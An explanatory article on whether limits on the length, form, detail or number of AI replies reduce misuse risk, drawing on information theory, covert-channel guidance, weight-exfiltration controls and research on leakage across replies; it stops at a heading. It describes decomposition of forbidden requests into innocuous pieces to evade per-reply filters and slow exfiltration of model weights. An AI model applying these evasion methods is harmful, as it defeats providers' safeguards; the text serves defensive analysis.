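# Limits on AI output length and form as a factor in misuse risk

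## What an output limit is and why it might reduce misuse

An output limit is a rule that restricts the length, form, level of detail or number of replies a person can get from an AI system. The safety question is how much harm a reply can do if the model may answer only in one sentence, or only with yes or no.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in answer to a request. Someone could misuse one to get help with a weapon, a break-in to a computer network or a scam. Developers already have several ways to try to prevent this. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University, Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) sorted them into four groups: editing the text a model learns from, training it further on chosen examples, training it on feedback about its answers, and filtering its inputs and outputs. All four methods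 work on content. An output filter, for instance, is often a second model that reads the finished reply and holds it back if it looks harmful, so it can miss harmful text that looks innocent. Ji and colleagues called today's methods "more like sledgehammers than scalpels" and noted that their success often depends on how determined the user is.

A cap on length or form can keep dangerous instructions out of a reply by leaving no room for them, so nobody has to recognise them as dangerous. A bare "yes" cannot contain a procedure, whatever the user's intent or wording. The cap also means that anyone who wants more has to ask again, which takes time and leaves a longer record. Whether this provides real protection depends on how much information the permitted replies can carry, which can be measured using information theory.

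### Measuring what a reply carries

The unit of information is the bit, which is the amount in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a tossed coin landed heads. Answers that are easier to guess carry less information on average. If "yes" comes up eight times in ten, the average is about 0.72 bits per answer. The idea goes back to 1948, when Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a message by the number of different messages the sender could have chosen. He took the logarithm of that number, so that two punched cards hold twice as much information as one.

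A few bits can distinguish more possibilities than one might expect, because each well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number that remain. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the game Twenty Questions as an example. Twenty yes-or-no answers can tell apart 2²⁰ objects, a little over a million.

A token is the unit of text a language model produces, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters or three quarters of a word, so a 75-word postcard takes about 100 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues count a token as at most about 17 bits of information, which assumes a vocabulary of some 100,000 equally likely tokens. Real prose carries far less because readers can guess many of its letters and words in advance. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* equates one or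 two sentences with about 30 tokens, or up to about 500 bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so limiting a model to one sentence can allow several hundred times as much information as limiting it to yes or no.

Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a channel can carry per use. A traffic light with three colours can carry at most about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) each time a driver looks at it. Shannon's example was the teletype, which has 32 symbols and can therefore carry five bits per symbol. He stressed that this was a maximum, and that the actual rate depends on what somebody feeds into the machine.

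A language model's output channel is everything a user can observe from its reply, including the text and its length, refusals, the response time and any probabilities the system shows. This definition affects how the channel's capacity is counted. For example, a model that may answer only "yes" or "no" but can also refuse has three possible replies, so each reply can carry up to about 1.6 bits rather than one.

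However, the number of bits in an answer does not measure how dangerous it is. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Telling someone how a coin landed takes one bit, the same as telling them which of two keys opens a safe. Two further terms account for content.

Leakage is how much one or more replies improve the user's knowledge of something the provider meant to withhold. A colleague who will not tell you her salary but admits it is above 50,000 has leaked some information about it. If she instead talks for an hour about her holiday, she gives you far more information but leaks nothing, because none of it is about her salary.

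Misuse uplift is how much more a malicious user can achieve with a model than without it. For example, if a whispered answer raises a cheating pupil's exam mark from 55 to 60, the uplift is five points, but if the answer was already on the classroom wall, the uplift is zero. Ji and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to make this kind of comparison, weighing the risk from models against what anyone can find on Google. Uplift also varies with the person, since a hint that helps a beginner may be no use to an expert.

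### Four kinds of limit

"Keep the answers short" can mean at least four different rules.

One kind of output limit is a cap on the length of a single reply. Commercial models have such caps, but they are much too high to keep information from users. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for a 2026 model, lists a maximum of 128,000 tokens per reply, some of which may go to reasoning that the user never sees. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 96,000 words, the length of a novel. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same maximum for Claude Fable 5.2 and 32,000 tokens for the older Claude Opus 4. These caps have risen as models have improved.

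A rule about form restricts the shape of a reply, for example to yes or no, a choice among listed options, or a set of fields to fill in. OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature lets developers supply a template that the model's answer has to fit. If every field is a choice from a short list, the reply can carry only a small amount of information, which is easy to calculate. One pick out of four options carries at most two bits. But a template can also contain free-text fields, such as the title, abstract and keywords in OpenAI's example for summarising research papers, and these let a reply carry much more. The template also doesn't fully determine what the developer receives, because their software can still detect a refusal, and a reply that hits the token cap breaks off unfinished.

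Limits on level of detail restrict how specific a reply may be, but not its length or form. These limits relate most directly to misuse, and OpenAI built them into GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the company's account of the method, describes three permitted responses: a full answer if the request is harmless, a high-level answer without operational detail if the subject is restricted, and a refusal with safer suggestions if even that would be too much. The test is whether a reply would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". For example, a question about how car thieves work may get only a broad overview of commonly known methods.

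Unlike a token cap, a limit on detail depends on the model's judgement. During training, Yuan and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiply the two scores, so a clearly unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is. This gives the model a strong tendency to avoid unsafe replies but does not guarantee that it will. *ALTSTEER* (2026) continues this line of research with a method intended to make refusals more informative without changing when the model refuses.

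Finally, a provider can cap total output over time. OpenAI does this with rate limits on GPT-6 Astra, which range from 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute for the lowest tier of customers to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute for the highest tier listed. Customers move up automatically as they use and spend more. These limits are separate from the cap on a single request. The distinction matters for safety because a strict cap on each reply does little to limit total output unless the provider also caps the number of replies. At 5,000 requests a minute, a model that answered only yes or no could give out up to 5,000 bits a minute, about the most that ten replies of a sentence or two could contain.

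### Who sets the limit

A limit works as a safeguard only if the person it should stop cannot lift it. A user who types "answer in one sentence" has set a limit, but can drop it in the next message. Most length controls that providers advertise are voluntary in this way. In its guidance on response length, OpenAI recommends setting a maximum number of tokens, using a "verbosity" setting that influences detail but is not a hard limit, and giving instructions such as a request for a 50-word summary. OpenAI's stated reasons for using these controls are cost, speed and relevance.

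Limits set by the provider, the company that runs the model, apply to everyone who uses the model through that company. Often, users reach the model through an app built by another developer, who can set a limit too. The developer's limit restricts the app's users if software enforces it, but may hardly restrict them if it is only a sentence in the instructions to the model. *LM-Scout* (2025), a study of Android apps, counted 52 that relied on written instructions to keep replies short and 13 that set a maximum number of tokens. It found that users could get around the written instructions.

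A provider's output limit applies only to the provider's own service. As Ji and colleagues pointed out, anyone can download an open model and alter it, and no company then controls how it is used. Somebody planning harm may therefore have access to both a strong model with safeguards and a weaker model that answers harmful requests. An output limit on the strong model can restrict only what the user gets from that model. It does not remove the user's own knowledge or the information available from the weak model.

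Tight output caps set by providers so far seem more common in research than in practice. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework, it named training and automated checks designed to block harmful responses as the protections against misuse.

### Why length and danger come apart

A length cap does not reduce misuse risk in proportion to the text it cuts. A model can write 3,000 words on the history of explosives, all of it available in any public library, and give a malicious reader no uplift, while a one-word reply can matter a great deal to someone who has done most of the work and is stuck between two options. The value of a short reply depends on what the user already has, and a provider usually cannot see that.

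OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduces its method with a user who asks for exact technical figures for setting off fireworks from a distance, and wants a concise answer. The figures might be for a display or for something worse. OpenAI's earlier model o3 supplied them, while GPT-5 declined and pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data instead. Asking for a short answer did not remove the danger, because the danger was in a few numbers. Yuan and colleagues likewise tie uplift in biology to how actionable and detailed a response is, not to how long it is.

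Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, widen the gap between the length of an answer and the work behind it. They can generate thousands of hidden tokens and then show the user a single line. A cap on the visible answer limits how much of that work the user can read, but the answer may still draw on all of it.

Output length can affect misuse risk. Most harmful projects take many steps, and a beginner who needs guidance through each one will get little from a single sentence. Longer texts also give a model more chances to produce something harmful, but the risk does not always rise with length. *TrustLDM* (2026), which tested models that fill in a text of preset length, found that harmful replies were more common at greater lengths in one setting. In others, they became rarer at the longest lengths because the text degenerated into repetition.

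An output limit also restricts legitimate users. A one-sentence limit hurts a student who needs a long explanation or a programmer who needs a whole file more than it hurts a patient wrongdoer with a narrow question. OpenAI makes the general point that a model can be safe if it refuses everything, and a model that may only answer yes or no is partway to that extreme.

A patient wrongdoer can also use decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller requests that each look harmless alone. For example, someone who wants to know the date of her own surprise party can ask one friend which Saturday he is busy, another when her sister's train gets in, and a third whether the garden will be free on the 14th. She can then work out the date from their answers, although nobody has told her.

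### The kinds of evidence

The strongest support for output limits comes from theorems about information flow. When a model can give only a few possible replies, a user can learn only a limited amount from them. A bound based on the number of possible replies holds for every user, however clever, provided the count covers the whole output channel. Turning this bound on information into a bound on harm requires further assumptions about how valuable the information is. Leakage measures are meant to narrow this gap by quantifying how much closer a set of replies has brought the user to a particular withheld answer.

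Experiments give a lower bound on how much help limited replies can provide. Researchers can keep the questions the same, narrow the replies and measure how much help still gets through, as Rinberg and colleagues did when they had a small model ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions. The result shows what one questioner managed with one method. A better questioner might get more, so a poor score does not prove that a limit is safe. Decomposition experiments test whether harmless-looking pieces add up to something that a safeguard would have refused as a whole. They cannot show uplift without a score for the same questioner working alone.

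Case reports from deployed systems can establish that real people spread misuse over many requests, but they cover only the cases somebody noticed and rarely show what the person would have achieved without the model. Tests of stateful monitors, which are safeguards that judge a user's requests together instead of one at a time, measure how much misuse the monitors catch and how many ordinary users they wrongly flag.

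## What theory guarantees when few replies are possible

If a system can give only M different replies, one reply can multiply a user's chance of guessing a secret by at most M. This result comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much a program's visible behaviour reveals about secret data. In misuse, the secret might be which of several approaches to a task works. The bound holds whatever the user asks and even if the model does everything it can to help, so a provider can rely on it even where safety training has failed.

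### The counting bound

Suppose a prize is behind one of eight doors. Someone who guesses has a one in eight chance of winning. If she can first ask one yes-or-no question, she can ask whether the prize is behind one of doors one to four, which leaves four doors and raises her chance to one in four. Asking only whether it is behind door one works equally well. One time in eight the answer is yes and she wins. Otherwise she guesses among the other seven doors, which wins her another eighth of all games. Both questions double her chance because each has two possible answers.

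Geoffrey Smith proved a general version of this in a 2009 paper, much of which appears in Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025). If every value of the secret is equally likely and the system answers without randomness, seeing the output multiplies the chance of guessing the secret correctly by exactly the number of possible outputs.

Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, proved without either assumption that a system with M possible replies can multiply a user's chance of guessing a secret by at most M. In their proof, p(x) is the chance that the secret is x, and p(y|x) is the chance that the system gives reply y when the secret is x. A user who sees y does best to guess the x for which p(x) × p(y|x) is largest. Adding up these largest values, one for each possible reply, gives the user's overall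 chance of being right. Since p(y|x) cannot exceed 1, no term can exceed the largest p(x), which is the chance of guessing right with no reply. The sum has M terms, so it is at most M times that chance.

A reply of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ forms, so it can multiply a user's chance of success by at most 2ᵇ. One yes-or-no answer can at most double that chance, and ten can raise it at most 1,024-fold. A user who starts with a one-in-a-million chance would therefore have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance after ten answers. Raising that user's chance from one in a million to certainty would take at least 20 bits, because 19 bits can multiply it by at most 524,288.

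Randomness can keep a system well below this ceiling. Braun and colleagues give the example of a system with three equally likely secrets and three possible replies, where the reply matches the secret two times in three. A user who trusts the reply guesses the secret correctly two times in three, up from one in three without it, so the chance only doubles even though there are three possible replies.

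The bound limits how many times larger the chance becomes, so its practical effect depends on how large the chance was at the start. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a login that accepts or rejects a password of 64 random bits. The answer is almost always "no", so on average it carries only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, although a yes-or-no channel has a capacity of one bit. One attempt doubles an outsider's chance of knowing the password from one in 2⁶⁴ to two in 2⁶⁴, which makes no practical difference. The same doubling takes someone who is down to two candidates from an even chance to certainty. Braun and colleagues proposed a second measure that separates these cases by taking the difference between the two chances instead of their ratio. The difference is one half for the person with two candidates and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the outsider.

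### Partial answers and costly mistakes

A user does not always need an exact answer. A treasure hunter who digs within a metre of the chest will find it. To cover such cases, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its usefulness. They proved that, whatever the scoring rule, a system can multiply the best expected score by no more than the largest factor by which it could raise the chance of an exact guess. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, calls this the "miracle" theorem. If the system has M possible replies, this factor is at most M.

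The theorem does not cover scores below zero, which is an important gap when assessing harm. Suppose a thief faces two identical doors, and would gain 100 from the one leading to a safe and lose 100 from the one leading to an alarm. Without information, the expected gain from trying a door is zero. One truthful bit identifying the right door raises it to 100, so the gain with a reply cannot be bounded by a multiple of the gain without one. Where failed attempts are expensive or dangerous, a very short reply can therefore make a project worth trying when it was not before.

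Mestel derived an exact formula for the most that a reply can reveal about any fact statistically related to what the system stores, even if the system doesn't store the fact itself. The number of possible replies limits this maximum too. A provider can apply this limit without knowing what a particular user wants to learn or whether the model's training data stated it outright.

### Many replies

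A user who receives n replies, each from a list of M, sees one of Mⁿ possible sequences. So n replies of b bits allow n times b bits, and the upper limit on the user's chance grows by a factor of 2ᵇ with every reply. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not raise this limit. Mestel treats a whole conversation as a single exchange in which the user submits a strategy, meaning a plan for what to do after every possible sequence of replies. A system without randomness can leak at most the logarithm of the largest number of different outputs the user could see under one strategy.

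A strict limit on each reply therefore guarantees little if the number of replies is unlimited. Under the bound, a hundred yes-or-no answers could multiply the user's chance of success by up to about 10³⁰. Once that factor exceeds the odds against the user, the bound allows a 100% chance of success, so it gives no protection.

The protection a cap gives also depends on how many guesses a person can test. Smith noted that m tries raise the probability of success to at most m times that of a single try. Ten answers can narrow a million candidates to fewer than a thousand, and a thousand tries then cover them all. A cap that looks adequate when a person gets one attempt may be useless if they can easily check candidates at home.

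Some systems leak much more slowly. Mestel proved that in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, the maximum possible leak grows either logarithmically with the length of the interaction, which Mestel calls "safe", or linearly, which Mestel calls "dangerous", and that an efficient algorithm can determine which. For example, a telephone line might answer "no" to every question until the first "yes", and then hang up for good. Over up to 1,000 questions, the caller can hear one of 1,001 possible sequences, which reveals at most about ten bits. If the line stayed open, the limit would be 1,000 bits. An ordinary chatbot stays open, and even a line that hangs up protects its secret only if the caller cannot call back under another name.

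### How much a short text allows

A limit of one or two bits per reply is far stricter than what a user would call a short answer. With a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, a reply of 100 tokens, about the length of a postcard, can take 100,277¹⁰⁰ forms, which is about 1,660 bits. The bound would then allow a reply to multiply someone's chance of guessing a secret by up to 2¹⁶⁶⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit.

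Nearly all of those forms are gibberish, and a compression program can remove the predictable part of ordinary prose. If 1.5 to 3 bits per token remain, a rough estimate that depends on the text and the program, the postcard carries about 150 to 300 bits. A user restricted to yes-or-no answers would need at least 150 of them to receive as much information. Even 150 bits is over seven times what it takes to pick one option out of a million.

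The compressed figure also gives weaker assurance than the count. The limit of 1,660 bits holds for any text the model could produce, whereas the range of 150 to 300 bits describes text that reads like normal prose. A provider could treat that range as a limit only if something forced every reply to be that predictable.

### Why averages can mislead

Compressed size is an average over many replies, and two systems with nearly the same average leakage can give a user very different chances of learning a secret. Smith showed this with two small programs, which are easiest to compare when the secret is a random 64-bit number.

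One program prints a 64-bit secret in full if the secret's last three bits are zeros, and otherwise prints the number 1. An observer therefore learns the entire secret in one run out of eight, even though the average leak under Shannon's measure is only about 8.2 bits, which suggests that nearly 56 bits stay hidden.

The other program always prints only the last nine bits. It leaks nine bits on average, slightly more than the all-or-nothing program, but the remaining 55 bits stay unknown, so an observer's chance of guessing the secret is about one in 36 million billion.

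Counting possible outputs shows the difference between the two programs. The one that prints nine bits has 512, while the all-or-nothing program has more than two billion billion. Smith therefore proposed measuring leakage by how much the output raises the chance of guessing the secret correctly. By that measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits, and the nine-bit program still leaks nine.

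A chatbot that usually answers in a few words but occasionally writes out all the information it has would resemble the all-or-nothing program. Its average reply would look safe. To get the guarantee, a provider has to enforce the cap on every reply, even when the model has malfunctioned or a user has manipulated it.

Smith's measure also has a limitation, because it considers only a single guess. A third program, which always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret, gets almost the same score as the all-or-nothing program because one guess succeeds about one time in eight with either. But an observer who gets eight guesses is sure to find the secret with the third program, and still fails about seven times in eight with the all-or-nothing program.

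### Everything the user can see

The count M has to include every output that users can tell apart, including refusals and differences in response time. If a system can answer yes, answer no or refuse, and users can distinguish ten response times, there are 30 possible replies and the capacity is 4.9 bits instead of one. If the system displays its confidence in "yes" as a probability from 0.00 to 1.00, that number alone has 101 possible values and can carry 6.7 bits. The guarantee has to cover the worst case, although a model that doesn't use its response time to signal will reveal much less.

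Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to keep the data from the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. For instance, the owner must receive a bill for the service, and the program could encode data in the amount. Lampson observed that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and this restriction is an early example of an output limit used for security. Eliminating the leak would take "more far-reaching measures", such as letting the customer determine the bill.

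Lampson also named covert channels, which are paths that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program can signal to other users of a shared computer by slowing it down. The effect may be tiny and noisy, but suitable coding can still get a message through more slowly. To confine a program completely, an engineer would have to find and block every such channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. A customer willing to accept some leakage could choose the cheaper alternative of limiting the channels' capacity.

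### Acceptable rates and short messages

The US Department of Defense set numerical thresholds for that alternative in its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classed a covert channel's bandwidth as "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed at which many computer terminals then ran. The department reasoned that a system could hardly be secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted systems to be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect a serious leak and respond.

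These thresholds were compromises, since slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for its legitimate users too. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) describes a database that accepts an update only if all 15 participants agree. One participant can signal to another by refusing, and random refusals by the rest would hide the signal. But if each participant randomly refuses 10% of the time, an honest user needs about five attempts per update, and at 35% the average rises to about 640. Moskowitz and Kang warned against producing a "secure brick", a system that is secure but unusable.

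The US government's later *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, from 1993, explained how to estimate the rates. Other activity on a computer might cut a channel's speed by as much as 75%, but analysts had to ignore this reduction because it would not always be present. In one worked example, a channel through the file system of a secure operating system had an estimated rate of about 48 bits per second, below the "high" threshold but far above the acceptable one. The guideline also noted that the capacities of channels used in parallel can add up, but the Orange Book did not require anyone to consider the total. A provider who limits each account separately leaves the same gap if one person can open several accounts or several people can pool their replies.

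Moskowitz and Kang objected to relying on capacity alone, because capacity is a long-run average rate and a short message may arrive before the rate gets close to that average. They described a channel that sends its first bit in one tick of the clock, its second in two ticks and its third in four, doubling each time. As the message grows, the average rate falls towards zero, so the channel's capacity is exactly zero bits per tick. Yet it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. A channel that delivers 100 bits in the first tick and pure noise ever after also has zero capacity.

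The proposed "small message criterion" supplements channel capacity by also considering how many bits a message has, how accurately it arrives, and how long it takes. A system's designer would decide what combination to tolerate and set stricter limits for more sensitive secrets. At the Orange Book's acceptable rate of one bit per second, a 128-bit encryption key leaks in just over two minutes.

The objection applies to rate limits but leaves the counting bound intact, because that bound concerns the total number of possible outputs and holds for any number of replies. A limit on bits per day guarantees nothing about a secret smaller than the daily limit, and for a larger secret it guarantees only a delay. To guarantee more than a delay, a provider has to cap the total number of bits a user can ever receive below the size of the secret.

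### Model weights and dangerous knowledge

Limits on output give strong protection to very large secrets, such as the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. Sending that much data in 100-token replies would take at least 9.6 billion replies.

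Anthropic uses this difference in size between model weights and text outputs to guard against theft. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold the weights. They were among more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice, but Anthropic singled them out as more specific to protecting weights. Copying the weights quickly causes unusual traffic that security systems can block. To avoid this, a thief would have to copy them slowly, which leaves more time in which the thief may be caught by other means. Anthropic expected its limits to become tight enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise taken over much of its systems.

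The limit protects a model mainly by delaying its theft. A two-terabyte model could leave a data centre in two days if the limit is one terabyte a day, but would take 200 days at ten gigabytes a day. A company cannot tighten the limit indefinitely, because its customers' replies leave by the same route. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, concluded that very slow leaks through a model's replies might sufficiently delay the theft of a whole model, but could still give away small secrets.

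Dangerous knowledge can be a small secret of this kind. WMDP, a public test of knowledge that could contribute to weapons or cyberattacks, has 3,668 questions with four options each. At two bits per question, the answer key fits in 7,336 bits, or 917 bytes. That is about the size of 150 words of plain text, and roughly two billion times smaller than the trillion-weight model. The Orange Book's three thresholds show how differently the same limit affects the answer key and the model.

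| Rate | Time for the answer key | Time for the model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 20 hours | 5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | 2 hours | 500,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | 73 seconds | 5,000 years |

Five replies of 100 tokens have room for the whole key. A system that named one option per reply would need 3,668 replies, fewer than the 5,000 requests per minute that OpenAI allows even its lowest tier of GPT-6 Astra customers.

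However, the answer key is a string of 3,668 letters from A to D, which is useless without the questions. Whoever wrote the questions and options did most of the work of reducing a large subject to a few bits, and a malicious user without such a list would have to do that work first. The comparison with model weights can therefore exaggerate the danger of short replies, and what a reply leaks has to be measured against what the user already believed. Being able to score well on a multiple-choice test is also far from being able to carry out an attack.

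Anthropic made a similar judgement about length when it designed its safeguards against misuse of Claude Opus 4. It aimed them at extended help through the many steps of making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not at single pieces of information that are already commonly available. In a longer report on the safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that would need only "relatively small amounts of guidance" from a model, and said it considered these less likely than the ones it had focused on.

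## Measuring dangerous knowledge leaked across replies

A filter that judges each reply separately can approve all of them and still let a user work out an answer it would have blocked. David Glukhov of the University of Toronto and co-authors made this argument in 2023. A year later they proposed a measure of how far a set of replies moves a user towards a forbidden answer. They used it to define a limit on what a model may reveal over many replies, and to work out how much that limit would reduce the model's usefulness to legitimate users.

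### Permitted parts of a forbidden whole

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a safeguard as a rule that sorts all possible texts into permitted and forbidden, and replaces any forbidden text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. The rule applies to one text at a time. But most pieces of a forbidden text also appear in harmless ones, and a rule that forbade all such pieces would end up forbidding single letters. A user can therefore collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them where no filter checks the result. Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his fiction, where several robots that may not harm people each carry out a step that seems innocent, and together the steps poison someone.

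The argument also applies when a model can give only two different replies, the tightest output limit that leaves it any use. If users can ask any question, a model that follows instructions well enough could still convey any text at one bit per reply, the most the counting bound allows. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 replies.

In practice, combining pieces can be much harder. A user who receives the letters of the alphabet has all the pieces of every forbidden text, but must already know the text to arrange them. In general, the user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that the risk needs to be assessed case by case. Their peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), also conceded that requiring a filter to be able to classify every text it might receive may be too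 conservative, since attackers may not reliably find the texts it can't classify, but it made no similar concession about combining permitted replies.

The strictest remedy they considered is to limit the form of replies. The provider approves a fixed set of reply templates in advance, and the model only picks one. If the provider also fixes the possible questions, the model becomes a large lookup table, and somebody could in principle check every combination of replies for danger. But 1,000 approved replies can form 10¹⁵ sequences of five, so the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check.

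### Scoring what the user learns

Tests of safeguards usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a model produces a forbidden text. If a woman worked out the date of her surprise party from her friends' answers, such a test would count no successes, because nobody told her the date. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring what the user learns instead. They assume that a forbidden question has a correct answer, and compare how probable the user thinks that answer is before and after seeing the replies.

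The obvious comparison is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. By that measure, a user who goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and one who goes from 0.001 to 0.009 have learned the same amount, since both probabilities grew ninefold. Yet one of them is now nearly sure of the answer, while the other still thinks it very unlikely. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by the final probability:

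leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With base-2 logarithms, the move from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.9 × log₂ 9, or about 2.85 bits, while the move from 0.001 to 0.009 scores about 0.03 bits.

The same reply can score very differently depending on what the reader already knows. A reply that makes someone certain of the right answer scores two bits if they had thought four options equally likely, but only 0.07 bits if they were already 95% sure of it. This makes the measure closer to misuse uplift than a count of possible replies.

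The measure also counts only movement towards forbidden answers. A user who becomes convinced of something harmless has learned a lot by the usual measures of information theory, but the provider has no reason to prevent it. As a side effect, the measure gives little credit for misleading someone. If a user's belief in the right answer drops from 0.9 to 0.45, the score is −0.45 bits, but if it drops to 0.01, the score is only −0.06 bits.

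### A limit on many replies together

To turn the measure into a safety condition, a provider chooses a number of replies, k, and a leakage limit, ε (epsilon). The expected leakage over k replies (the average across the replies the system might give) must not exceed ε for any k questions the user asks and any starting beliefs within a specified range.

An output limit automatically meets a version of this condition, because replies cannot leak more about a forbidden answer, on average, than the total information they carry. But a total limit of one bit would allow only a single yes-or-no answer, whatever the subject, whereas a limit on leakage could in principle let a model write whole books on subjects unrelated to the forbidden answer.

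Checking the condition directly would mean examining every possible set of k questions, which is not feasible. Glukhov and colleagues instead proved a composition theorem, which starts from a limit on single replies. If a defence keeps the expected leakage of every individual reply to at most ε, then

expected leakage over k replies ≤ kε + dependence term

The dependence term measures how much the replies reveal about one another once the forbidden answer is fixed. Suppose the party could be on either of two Saturdays. One friend says the party is on the same day as Tom's football match, and another says the match is on the 14th. If the match was equally likely to be on either Saturday, and equally likely to clash with the party or not, she learns nothing about the date from either remark alone. Both ε and kε are therefore zero, but she can work out the date from the two remarks together.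 The date is worth one bit, and the dependence term has to account for all of it.

The term is zero if, given the forbidden answer, the replies are independent of one another or fully determined. For instance, once the date is fixed, "Is it before the 15th?" and "Is it on a Saturday?" each have only one correct reply. The total leak is then at most the sum of the individual leaks, so twenty replies that each leak at most 0.05 bits leak at most one bit together. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this condition could hold when the model has a single true answer and all its replies follow from it. The match example shows why a provider cannot simply assume that it does. Combinations are studied because pieces that are harmless alone can be revealing together, and in that case adding up the individual leaks gives too low a figure.

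The theorem covers only questions fixed in advance and a defence that ignores earlier replies. A real user can choose each question after reading the previous answer, as the attackers in the paper's experiment could. The counting bound still applies when users adapt their questions in this way.

The result adapts earlier work on privacy. Organisations once tried to anonymise data by deleting names, but people could still be identified from combinations of other details. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, addresses this problem by adding random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect what is published. In *Pufferfish Privacy*, Nuradha and Goldfeld (2022) studied a more general framework that lets the data's owner specify which facts are sensitive and what outsiders may already know. Glukhov and colleagues modelled their theorem on results from that study.

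### A defence that answers at random

The proposed defence returns the model's real reply with probability t, and otherwise returns something that reveals nothing, such as a blank. It borrows from a survey technique that protects respondents by adding randomness to their answers. The provider sets t by dividing the leakage allowed per reply by the maximum expected leakage from any single real reply. If no reply could exceed the allowance, t is 1 and the model always returns its real reply.

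Suppose a provider allows one bit of leakage over 100 replies, the dependence term is zero, and the worst real reply would leak two bits, for example by revealing which of four equally likely codes opens a safe. The allowance is 0.01 bits per reply, so t is 0.01 / 2, or 0.5%. A user would get one real reply for every 200 questions on average, which makes the model almost useless. Allowing the same bit over ten replies instead of 100 would raise t only to 5%.

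Every question has the same probability of getting a blank, so a blank reveals nothing as long as response times do not depend on the question. An ordinary filter's refusal, by contrast, shows that the question touched on a restricted subject.

However, the defence makes full disclosures rare but doesn't reduce how much each one reveals. A user who asked for the safe's code 100 times would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one real reply, and so learning the code. The system would still meet its safety condition, because the expected leakage would be 0.79 bits, within the one-bit limit. Smith's program that occasionally prints an entire secret has the same weakness.

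The proofs also average over all the answers the user considers possible, which can hide cases where the user learns a forbidden answer for certain. For example, a user might think a forbidden answer has a 10% chance of being right and consult a model that always tells the truth. She sees a 90% chance that the model will rule the answer out, so her expected leakage is only 0.1 × log₂ 10, or 0.33 bits. A one-bit limit on expected leakage would allow this, even though she learns the answer for certain if it is right, a leakage of 3.3 bits.

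### The cost to legitimate users

If blanks are worthless to legitimate users, the random defence reduces the expected value of the model's replies to a fraction t of what it was. In the example of the safe, the replies would keep 0.5% of their value.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under every defence that satisfies their condition, there is a limit on what legitimate users can learn from a reply about a question of their own. They can learn at most ε plus two other amounts. The first is how uncertain their question would remain to someone who already had the malicious user's knowledge. The second is how much the reply would teach the malicious user about permitted answers. To find the limit, the provider has to work out this sum for every forbidden question and every starting belief, then take the smallest result.

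A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar may want to know how to open the same lock. An answer to the burglar's question would also answer the apprentice's, so both further amounts in the bound can be close to zero, and the apprentice can learn little more than ε. Knowing how to open the lock wouldn't help someone work out a bread recipe, so the bound leaves plenty of room for a useful answer to a person who wants one.

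The random defence blanks out recipes as often as advice on locks. A provider could apply it only to suspicious questions, but decomposition relies on questions that do not look suspicious. Length caps also restrict harmless and harmful answers alike. The bound leaves open whether a better defence could withhold advice on locks and still provide recipes. Glukhov and colleagues mentioned unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge, as one candidate, but noted that it would need guarantees.

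### The experiment

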